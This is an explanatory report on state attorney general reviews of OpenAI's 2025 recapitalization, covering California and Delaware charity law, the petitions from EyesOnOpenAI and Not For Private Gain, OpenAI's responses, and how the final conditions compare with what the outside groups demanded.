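# Should community coalitions have a formal voice in state attorney general reviews of AI lab conversions?

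## How does an attorney general review a charity's restructuring, and where does the public come in?

In most U.S. states, the attorney general supervises charities and can sue those that misuse their property. This work usually gets little attention, but it drew more in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out to change its structure. A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. (now the OpenAI Foundation), controls the company, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, reviewed the change. Both agreed in October 2025 not to oppose it.

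The deal, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit stayed in control. Critics often called the plan a "conversion", meaning a change from nonprofit to for-profit, although the nonprofit did not convert in the end.

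Many outsiders tried to shape the result. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, called on Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, in a petition that the San Francisco Foundation published. Not For Private Gain, a separate group of former OpenAI staff, legal scholars and AI safety advocates, wrote to both attorneys general. None of them had a formal voice, meaning a legal right to at least one of these: notice of the deal, the documents behind it, a hearing or comment period, a reasoned answer, or the power to enforce the result.

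### Who protects a charity's assets

Charitable assets are the money, shares, control rights and other property that a nonprofit may use only for its stated purpose. This restriction applies even when a donor attaches no condition to a gift. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), the California Supreme Court ruled that a charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for its declared purpose, just as if each donor had written that purpose into the gift. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, cited the ruling in a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta about OpenAI.

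OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its assets are harder to determine. Public Citizen pointed out that the nonprofit had reported assets of about $18.5 million, while investors valued the for-profit arm it controlled at $86 billion. Almost everything at stake lay in the nonprofit's control of that company and claim on its future profits.

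When a parent sets up a private trust for two children, the children can sue a trustee who takes the money. A charity's beneficiaries are the public or some large part of it. If all of them could sue, the charity might spend its funds fighting everyone who disliked its decisions, but if nobody could, its directors would answer to no one. The law compromises by making one public official, the attorney general, responsible for most of the enforcement.

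In California this rule appears in the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. Section 12598 of the act, in the Government Code (State of California, *2024 California Code*, 2024), gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The attorney general can sue a charity, recover the cost of lawyers and experts from the defendants, and suspend a charity's registration. The section also covers the assets of "public benefit corporations", which are a kind of charity under California's nonprofit law. OpenAI's public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company under Delaware law.

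Delaware had a role because OpenAI incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's claim rests on OpenAI's business and assets in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which ended Bonta's review, cites provisions of the supervision act that cover out-of-state nonprofits with either.

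It is not settled how far that reach goes. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation normally governs how a corporation runs itself, and a lawyer could argue that this left Delaware in charge. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025), the company's lawyers declined to argue the point, saying that OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. The question never reached a court in this review.

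Some critics think the arrangement is out of date. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) objected to leaving such a consequential decision to two state officials. He argued that attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account, and he proposed a federal charter for leading AI labs instead. Delaware's review seems to contradict his point about resources, because Jennings hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Political will is harder to judge, because so little of either review took place in public.

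### From nonprofit to recapitalization

The main events ran as follows.

- 2015: OpenAI incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit. By OpenAI's own account, its founders expected donations to pay for the research.
- 2019: The cost of computing power had outrun anything that donors would give, so the board created a "capped-profit" arm. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake (100 times, in the first round) and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control.
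- November 2023: The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. Two months later Public Citizen urged Bonta to investigate whether the for-profit arm was now running the nonprofit.
- 9 October 2024: Jennings opened Delaware's review, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert.
- 6 December 2024: Bonta's office sent OpenAI a letter of inquiry.
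- Late December 2024: OpenAI announced that it planned to set up a PBC. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control.
- 10 and 13 October 2025: OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization.
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the memorandum of understanding (MOU), in which Bonta undertook not to object, on stated conditions. Jennings announced her own Statement of No Objection the next day.

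Accounts differ slightly on whether the December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* noted that OpenAI had stopped short of saying that control would move to the for-profit side. The Delaware Department of Justice later said the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board had decided only in May to keep the nonprofit in charge. Ending the nonprofit's control therefore seems to have been an active plan for some months.

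It is less clear who brought about the reversal. OpenAI credited "civic leaders" and its talks with the two attorneys general, as Frazier recounts. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and did not mention outside groups. Each had reasons to describe it that way, and neither account shows how much the letters and petitions contributed.

In the letter of inquiry, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, reminded OpenAI that its founding papers irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. He gave OpenAI until 8 January 2025 to provide details of the restructuring plan, the value of the assets and how it meant to transfer them. When The Markup asked whether OpenAI had answered, a spokesperson for Bonta's office would not comment on an ongoing investigation.

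According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, the office's standard practice is not to discuss pending investigations or even confirm that it has received a complaint, and to keep its findings confidential unless it brings a formal enforcement action. The stated reason is to protect both complainants and charities, which makes sense when, say, a bookkeeper reports a director for theft. It fits less well when the charity has announced its plans publicly and dozens of organizations have already complained in public. OpenAI, meanwhile, was discussing its plans with the office in detail.

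### The ordinary notice rule

The State of California's *Corporations Code section 5913* requires a charity to give the attorney general written notice 20 days before it sells, transfers or otherwise disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. The rule does not cover transactions in the ordinary course of the charity's activities, and the attorney general can waive it in writing.

The California Attorney General's guide lists the papers that should go with the notice:

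- a letter from a director or attorney describing the deal
- the purchase agreement, with the board minutes and resolutions that authorized it
- a current financial statement
- the articles of incorporation of the charity and of any other corporation in the deal

The office may also request an independent appraisal, or other evidence that the price and terms are fair to the charity.

The California Attorney General's regulations in the *California Code of Regulations* define "substantially all" as at least 75% of the value of the charity's assets, by either book value or market value. A charity cannot avoid the rule by splitting one deal into several smaller ones. The notice must include every material fact, including any opposition that the charity knows of or expects. The deal's critics come into the procedure only at this point, through the charity's description of them.

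Under section 5913 of the State of California's *Corporations Code*, a charity must notify the attorney general and wait 20 days, but it doesn't need permission. An attorney general who dislikes the deal has to negotiate or go to court. To actually convert into a business corporation, however, a California charity with any assets needs the attorney general's written consent and must certify that all its charitable assets will go to another charity. The code also requires consent for nonprofit hospitals and other health facilities, and in those cases the attorney general must hold at least one public meeting before deciding.

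The ordinary rule doesn't include such a meeting. The notice and the attorney general's reply go into the charity's Public File at the state registry, except for papers the office agrees to keep confidential, such as trade secrets. But nobody has to announce that a notice has arrived, so a member of the public would have to know when to look, and there is no comment period.

It is doubtful that even this rule bound OpenAI. According to the guide, the notice requirements apply to charities formed in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI also maintained that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion. The MOU records that OpenAI gave notice on 10 and 13 October 2025 but does not name the provision that required it. The two sides signed 17 days after the first notice and more than ten months after Lamerdin's letter. The bargaining must have been nearly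 over by the time OpenAI gave notice, so a right to see the notice would have come too late to help outsiders much.

### Standing and relators

A group that disagrees with an attorney general's decision needs standing, the legal right to bring a matter before a judge, to go to court itself. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust: the charity itself or a member suing in its name, its officers and directors, anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get them back), and the attorney general. The section does not list groups whose only connection to the charity is concern for its mission.

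The one other route under the same section is for the attorney general to let a private party sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was already suing OpenAI in federal court when he and Shivon Zilis, a fellow plaintiff, applied to Bonta for relator status. Bonta's office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, which OpenAI's lawyers filed with the court the next day as an attachment to the company's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

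Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, gave the office's reasons in a letter. She did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). She also wrote that a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought", but that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025).

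Musk's lawyers told the federal judge that the refusal was not final and that they might seek review in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). They also pressed the office to reconsider. Noble replied in June that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was answering only as a courtesy, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

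Bonta's response to Musk is a poor guide to how he would treat a coalition of nonprofits. Most such groups do not compete with OpenAI and have not tried to buy it, so the objection about personal stake would be weaker, though a foundation that hoped to receive some of the assets might face a similar one. The episode does show how much discretion the attorney general has over who becomes a relator.

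The refusal did not end Musk's own case, which partly concerned his past donations to OpenAI and was weeks from trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). A group that has never donated to OpenAI would have no claim based on donations.

### The five parts of a formal voice

Measured against the five parts of a formal voice, the outside groups had very little in the OpenAI review.

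No one was required to notify them, and they learned of the plan from the press, starting with a Reuters report in September 2024, and from OpenAI's announcements.

Community coalitions had access to, at most, the Public File. The regulations let the public inspect a charity's notice, but it is uncertain whether they covered OpenAI's notice, and a charity can ask the attorney general's office to withhold confidential papers. Bonta based his decision on information that OpenAI and its advisers supplied during the review, and the notice rules give the public no general right to see such information.

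Anyone may send the attorney general a complaint, anonymously if they like, and registry staff will review it, according to the California Attorney General's guide. The coalition used this route. But a complaint does not trigger a hearing or a comment period, and the people who send one get no chance to respond to what the charity tells the office in private.

The office also did not owe them a reasoned answer. The regulations provide for written replies on some matters, such as loans to directors, but those go to whoever requested approval. Musk was the outsider who got written reasons from Bonta's office, because he had applied for a specific legal status and the office had to decide whether to grant it.

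Only the attorney general can enforce the conditions on OpenAI. The California Attorney General and OpenAI are the only parties to their agreement, and any dispute under it goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI broke a condition and Bonta or a successor chose to do nothing, the agreement would give the coalition no way to compel enforcement.

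## What did the outside groups ask for, and how did OpenAI respond?

The outside groups had no legal right to take part, so they wrote letters. They all objected to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but they wanted different remedies. EyesOnOpenAI wanted the charitable assets moved to charities independent of OpenAI, while Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep its power over the technology.

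### EyesOnOpenAI's letter and petition

Two California nonprofits, the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, co-chaired the coalition, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, has spoken for it, including in a 2026 press release from the Economic Security Project.

The coalition first wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025 (the letter's first page misprints the year as 2024). The leaders of 27 foundations and nonprofits signed the letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), but no unions did. The signatories thanked Bonta for the investigation he had already begun. They asked him for a meeting and urged him to sue to stop the restructuring until the charitable assets were safe.

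By 9 April, when the coalition filed its 29-page petition, it had roughly doubled. The new signers included the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the grocery workers' UFCW Western States Council and United Domestic Workers. Large grantmakers also signed, including The California Endowment, the James Irvine Foundation and Omidyar Network. Most of the rest were advocacy and service groups, such as PICO California, Color of Change and Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California. Only a handful, such as TechEquity and Oakland Privacy, work mainly on technology.

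The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) traces the problem to 2019, when OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources out of the nonprofit and into the new capped-profit arm. The petitioners conceded that this was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, but they objected to the terms. They said Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2%. They took these figures from press reports and investment commentary because the contracts are not public.

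They also argued that OpenAI should have notified the attorney general of the 2019 transfer under section 5913, which requires notice 20 days in advance. OpenAI later answered that it had reported the change to the office, citing an annual registration filing from November 2020, about 20 months after the change. The section may not bind a Delaware nonprofit, but the filing is still weak evidence that the office had a chance to review the deal in time.

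The petitioners next objected to a change in the nonprofit's stated purpose. In 2020 OpenAI removed a commitment to try to open source its technology, meaning to release it for anyone to use and modify. The petitioners acknowledged good arguments against open-source AI, but they argued that OpenAI had changed the purpose to suit Microsoft, its new partner, and that the assets it already held remained tied to the original purpose. The timing is consistent with their claim about Microsoft but does not prove that OpenAI made the change for that reason.

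The petitioners put more weight on November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman for not being candid with it and then took him back under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The petitioners concluded that the nonprofit controlled the company only on paper, since its directors could not uphold their most important decision. The episode is probably their best evidence, because it tested the board's power in practice. But it doesn't show that the board would lose every such dispute, and OpenAI's staff may have backed Altman for reasons other than money.

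Lastly, the petitioners argued that OpenAI had failed two requirements that federal tax law sets for tax-exempt charities, given how much investors stood to make. A charity must operate for charitable purposes, and its earnings must not go to private individuals.

They asked Bonta to do the following:

- investigate, using legal discovery and forensic accounting, to establish what the assets were and who had benefited from them
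- sue to halt the restructuring until he had resolved the concerns about assets, control and purpose
- require a valuation that included the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and came to at least $97.4 billion, the amount that a group led by Musk had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February
- have all the charitable assets distributed to new or existing charities that were fully independent of OpenAI

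The coalition's press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, gave a much larger figure for the charitable assets, "up to $300 billion". That was investors' valuation of the whole company, including their own stakes.

Newspapers reported the petition as an attempt to block the conversion. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, told Politico that the coalition wasn't trying to stop it, only to make sure that assets built up for the public stayed with the public. Both descriptions can be true if the coalition sought a halt in order to get the assets valued and transferred. The coalition might therefore have accepted a fully for-profit OpenAI at the right price.

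The petitioners did not ask for a public hearing, a comment period, access to the documents that OpenAI was giving Bonta, or written reasons at the end of the review. The January letter did not include these requests either, even though its signers pointed out that California requires public input when a nonprofit health provider converts. They wanted a private meeting with Bonta, and they repeated that hope in April. They may have seen no point in asking for a procedure that the law did not require, or they may have expected to get further in private. Either way, the case for a formal voice can't rest on Bonta having refused a hearing, because the groups did not request one in these documents.

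Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would oblige the attorney general's office to respond. The petitioners cited no rule requiring a response. The January letter refers to the office's ordinary complaint system, which does not guarantee a reasoned answer.

The petitioners also had a possible conflict of interest, because several signers are grantmakers and the group did not exclude itself from the "existing" charities that might receive the assets. Two signers, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, were created through health conversions in the 1990s. That history gave them relevant experience, but also a reason to see a conversion as a source of money for foundations.

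### Keeping control of the technology

Not For Private Gain sent its first letter to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April 2025. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Other signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

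Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that even a fair price could not make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over one of the few companies that might build AGI, because no sum of money could buy that much influence again. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would spend its new wealth on health care, education and science, which are worthy causes but not the purpose stated in its founding documents. The signers compared this to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

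This argument also counts against EyesOnOpenAI's approach if the coalition would have accepted a large enough endowment in exchange for the business. The two positions are closer if the independent charities received the control rights themselves. The petitioners wanted the valuation to include control but did not explain whether a new charity would exercise it or be paid for giving it up.

The letter listed six safeguards that the December plan put at risk:

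- profit came second to the mission
- the leadership had a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce
- investors' profits had a cap
- a majority of the board was independent
- any AGI would belong to the nonprofit
- OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first

The signers asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, stop the restructuring and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. They also wanted "parties with a special interest in the matter" to be able to enforce the duty to the mission, as well as attorneys general and directors. This would have let some outsiders go to court, which came closer to a formal voice than anything in EyesOnOpenAI's petition. But the signers did not define a special interest, and a court might well decide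 that a housing charity or an AI researcher did not have one.

When OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, Not For Private Gain sent a follow-up that called the change a possible step in the right direction but explained why "control" might mean little. Every director of a PBC, including those the nonprofit appoints, has a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If the nonprofit fired a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might make the same choice. The attorneys general would also have lost some oversight, because they supervise the nonprofit's board and have little say over a PBC's.

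The group mainly asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to state that its directors and officers owe their first duty to the mission. It also wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit's board, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or another enforcement system at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general's current oversight. These requests were narrow enough for a regulator to write into an agreement, and none required valuing the company.

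Public Citizen had campaigned on the issue the longest. It wrote to Bonta four times between January and September 2024, and to both attorneys general that December. It argued that the nonprofit had become a rubber stamp and should dissolve, with its assets going to independent charities. After OpenAI announced a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit in September 2025, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* repeated the demand. It added that if the deal went ahead, the payment should at least go to a recipient other than OpenAI's nonprofit.

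### OpenAI's reply

In its first public answer to the petition, OpenAI said of the nonprofit, "We're not selling it, we're doubling down on its work," according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The company also pointed to a new commission that would advise on its charitable work.

OpenAI responded in full on 15 May 2025, when its lawyers at Jenner & Block and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz sent Bonta a 13-page letter. They wrote that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions", that the nonprofit was not converting, and that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work.

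That was true on 15 May, but not when the coalition filed. Its petition quoted OpenAI's December announcement that the PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. OpenAI dropped that plan ten days before its lawyers replied. The lawyers could fairly say that the petition was out of date, but not that the coalition had misunderstood the plan.

OpenAI's lawyers denied that it had diverted charitable assets, which they defined narrowly, as mainly the nonprofit's financial stakes in the capped-profit arm. The nonprofit still held those stakes, so in their view nothing had been diverted. They said it had received the stakes in 2019 in return for what it transferred, at a fair value set by an independent valuation, but did not disclose that value. The petitioners had also counted the power to run the company as an asset, and argued that the nonprofit had lost this power in practice.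 The lawyers responded that after November 2023 OpenAI added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. They also rejected as "outrageous" the suggestion that employees had supported Altman for the money.

They answered the tax claim by pointing to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. They argued that a charity may own a business that makes other people money, as long as the charity stays in control and the business serves the charity's mission. They noted that Bonta's office, in turning down Musk, had already said that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service. They did not respond to the open-source claim.

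Finally, the lawyers argued that none of the requested remedies applied. They said Bonta could not halt a plan that no longer existed and had no reason to set a value on control that the nonprofit was keeping. They called Musk's bid a sham and dismissed the comparison with the 1990s health conversions because the law on those conversions covers only health facilities.

The point about valuation was only partly right. Even with control unchanged, the nonprofit was about to trade its claim on all profits above the cap for ordinary shares, and somebody had to decide how many shares that claim was worth. The lawyers promised a "substantial" stake but gave no number. Public Citizen later argued that even $100 billion might be too little, because OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion partly on the expectation that the cap would be removed.

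The letter settled one of Not For Private Gain's questions. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. Any change in the mission would also require the nonprofit's consent. But the group's central objection was that the directors would balance the mission against other interests, and the lawyers confirmed that they would, as Delaware law provides.

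### The Nonprofit Commission

Alongside the legal argument, OpenAI ran a consultation of its own. It named the members of its Nonprofit Commission on 15 April 2025, six days after the petition. They were:

- Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union
- Monica Lozano, a former newspaper editor and education foundation president
- Robert Ross, former chief executive of The California Endowment
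- Jack Oliver, former co-chairman of the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group

The convener, Daniel Zingale, had advised three California governors and worked at The California Endowment. Two of the five people came from a foundation that had signed the coalition's petition, so the coalition could hardly dismiss the group as industry figures.

The Commission asked many organizations for input, including every petitioner. Over three months it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. The San Francisco Foundation took part in a listening session, and the commissioners' report quoted it and two other petitioners, PICO California and the Kapor Foundation. The commissioners wrote that they had initiated every meeting and that OpenAI had given them "unfettered access" to its most senior researchers.

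The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) made ten recommendations in *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, which it sent to OpenAI's board in July. Much of the report is abstract, including its discussion of "civic architecture", but some proposals are concrete. The commissioners wanted an emergency fund for struggling community groups, designed with those groups and paid out quickly. They wanted term limits for the staff who award grants, and public reports on how outside input had changed the nonprofit's decisions. They also suggested that an independent author assess OpenAI and its competitors a year later.

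On some points they came close to the petitioners' concerns. They called for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets and strong rules on conflicts of interest, and they described supervision by the two attorneys general as a strength. But their plan assumed that the OpenAI nonprofit would hold and spend the money, and they did not propose moving the assets to other charities.

OpenAI's board had asked the commissioners for feedback and recommendations on the company's philanthropy. They had no power over the restructuring, the valuation or the choice of directors, and their recommendations were not binding, as Newsday reported. In May, about two months before the report was finished, the board had already settled the main question of whether the nonprofit would keep control. The board responded to the report by thanking the commissioners and calling the contributions "valuable input",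 but it did not commit to any of the recommendations.

OpenAI later created a grant program called the People-First AI Fund, a name that echoes the report's title. Such grants can help the groups that receive them, but they do not meet the petitioners' demand that the assets themselves be taken out of OpenAI's control.

Outsiders had doubts about the Commission from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, presented it as an attempt to fix OpenAI's image. The commissioners wrote in their report that some of the people they consulted were also skeptical, which they attributed to a long history of "symbolic inclusion". Participants told them that consultation often comes after decisions have been made. At a session in Southern California, someone said OpenAI should help communities "meaningfully govern", not just pay them. Brandon Nicholson of the Hidden Genius Project, a youth charity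 that works with OpenAI, said "we've already lost" if communities are left hoping that the company will listen.

The Commission gave community groups an organized chance to speak and a published record of what some of them said, neither of which the attorneys general were obliged to offer. But the company under review had chosen the questions and didn't have to act on what the groups told it.

### Did outside pressure cause the May 2025 reversal?

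The timing suggests that the outside groups might have influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI reversed course less than four weeks after the petition and less than three weeks after Not For Private Gain's first letter. The company publicly credited civic leaders and the attorneys general, and its lawyers repeated this to Bonta. Not For Private Gain took the decision as a sign that the nonprofit's board was "responsive to external concerns".

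Both state reviews were under way before the coalition sent its first letter, and Bonta's had begun nearly eight weeks earlier. The San Francisco Foundation and its partners wrote in their petition that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns raised "by ourselves and others". Public Citizen has a better claim to have influenced him, because it had already written to him four times when the investigation began, although there is no public evidence that its letters prompted the investigation.

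OpenAI also faced pressure from several other sources that spring. Musk was suing to block the restructuring, with support from Meta, former employees and civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. His $97.4 billion bid had made it harder to hand over control cheaply. Any of these could have influenced the board, and all came within a few months of each other.

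OpenAI's thanks to "civic leaders" are hard to interpret. Its lawyers used the phrase for both the petitioners and the people the Commission was consulting. OpenAI also had a reason to be generous with its thanks, since it was asking Bonta not to object and telling him how well it got on with California's nonprofits.

The content of the decision is better evidence. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, which was Not For Private Gain's central request, but without the details the group thought essential. EyesOnOpenAI got almost nothing it had asked for. Blackwell said the announcement did not address "the fundamental problem", the nonprofit's lack of independence from profit-seeking, and again called for the assets to go to a separate public trust. If the petition had been the main cause, one would expect OpenAI to have made some concession on independence or the transfer of assets.

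The attorneys general had the most leverage. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that recent investments depended on a change of structure in the near term, so a lawsuit by either state could have put that money at risk. No outside group could make a comparable threat, though Musk perhaps could. The letters and petitions probably mattered mostly because they gave the two offices arguments and made a quiet approval politically harder. The public record doesn't show how large that effect was, because both offices negotiated in private.

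## What did the October 2025 conditions give these groups?

The safety advocates got much of what they wanted on safety decisions, but the coalition did not get its central demand, that the charitable assets be transferred to independent charities.

Bonta's conditions are in the MOU between the California Attorney General and OpenAI, and Jennings's are in her Statement of No Objection. Most of the terms match, but only California secured a promise to keep the nonprofit and the PBC headquartered in the state.

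### How the terms compare with the demands

As OpenAI's lawyers had promised in May, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and must approve any change to the mission. These powers last as long as the nonprofit holds special shares called Class N (paragraphs 2 and 7). The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell the company or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors.

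The nonprofit can also remove directors, but so can the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) drew attention to a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Investors could use this clause against directors they thought too devoted to the mission. That would be hard at present because the nonprofit owns about 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes.

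On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests (paragraph 8). On other issues, they have a PBC's ordinary duty to balance the two. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not clearly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with its mission.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety (paragraph 9). It can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it (paragraph 11). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the PBC's board meetings but may not sit on that board (paragraph 10). A September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC set out the committee's exact powers. OpenAI must give the contract to Bonta's office, but it has published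 neither document.

| Request | Who made it | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the charitable assets to independent charities | EyesOnOpenAI, Public Citizen | No. The OpenAI nonprofit keeps them. |
| Value the assets, including control, at $97.4 billion or more | EyesOnOpenAI | The nonprofit got about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion, and kept control. The MOU contains no valuation. |
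| Find out through forensic accounting who had benefited | EyesOnOpenAI | The MOU contains no accounts or findings. |
| Put the mission first in the PBC's certificate of incorporation | Not For Private Gain | Yes for safety and security, otherwise no. |
| Let the nonprofit fire the PBC's directors and executives | Not For Private Gain | Yes for directors, no for executives. |
| Keep a majority of independent directors | Not For Private Gain | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent. |
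| Keep the promise to help a safer project that is close to AGI | Not For Private Gain | The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise, but its certificate of incorporation does not. |
| Keep the cap on investors' profits | Not For Private Gain | No. |
| Keep any AGI in the nonprofit's hands | Not For Private Gain | No. |
| Let parties with a "special interest" enforce the mission | Not For Private Gain | No. |

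The nonprofit's stake was worth more than the coalition's minimum, and the nonprofit did not have to give up control to get it. But that minimum came from Musk's bid, and investors' valuation of OpenAI had risen a good deal since then. The coalition also cared more about who would hold the assets than about how much they were worth.

### Reactions

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". He described a "robust investigation" over the previous year and a half, which would put its start in spring 2024, months before his letter of inquiry and before EyesOnOpenAI's first letter. If that date is right, the coalition's claim to have prompted the investigation is even weaker.

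Jennings called the talks "a long and intensive negotiation", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Not For Private Gain quoted her as telling the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy" about going to court.

The coalition was angry. In LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the same people could sit on both boards. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said the deal had not changed the for-profit's influence over the nonprofit. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the terms called for a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but he wanted to know who would sit on it.

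The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Public Citizen's Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 was an attempt to do so, but its failure somewhat supports Weissman's view.

Not For Private Gain judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its main concern was the overlap between the boards. At the time, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so most of the people who could dismiss the PBC's directors were PBC directors themselves.

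### What outside groups can do under the agreement

The MOU gives outside groups no right to receive notice, comment or enforce its terms. The nonprofit must give the attorney general's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a move out of California (paragraph 19). The MOU applies the filing rules for charities to these notices but does not specify whether the public may read them.

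The office can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the reasonable cost to the nonprofit (paragraph 20). It can also meet members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and senior people from the PBC every quarter (paragraph 18). The MOU does not require anyone to publish an agenda or minutes. The terms apply only to the two parties (paragraph 23), whose disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court (paragraph 24).

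Paragraph 17 comes closest to giving outsiders a right. It requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission, which goes beyond what Delaware law requires of a PBC. But the paragraph does not list what the report must cover, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the safety committee, and nobody has to answer questions about the report.

### Who valued the nonprofit's stake?

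The $130 billion figure is 26% of the roughly $500 billion at which investors valued the company. It doesn't show whether 26% was a fair exchange for the nonprofit's earlier stake and its claim on profits above the cap.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares, so outsiders cannot calculate the whole package's value. Not For Private Gain feared that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution.

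Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two leaders of the coalition, wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that "no independent appraiser" had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. This is only partly consistent with the official documents. Jennings had hired Moelis & Company, an independent adviser, "to fully analyze the proposed transaction", and one of her stated aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. But her office's announcement does not include what Moelis concluded.

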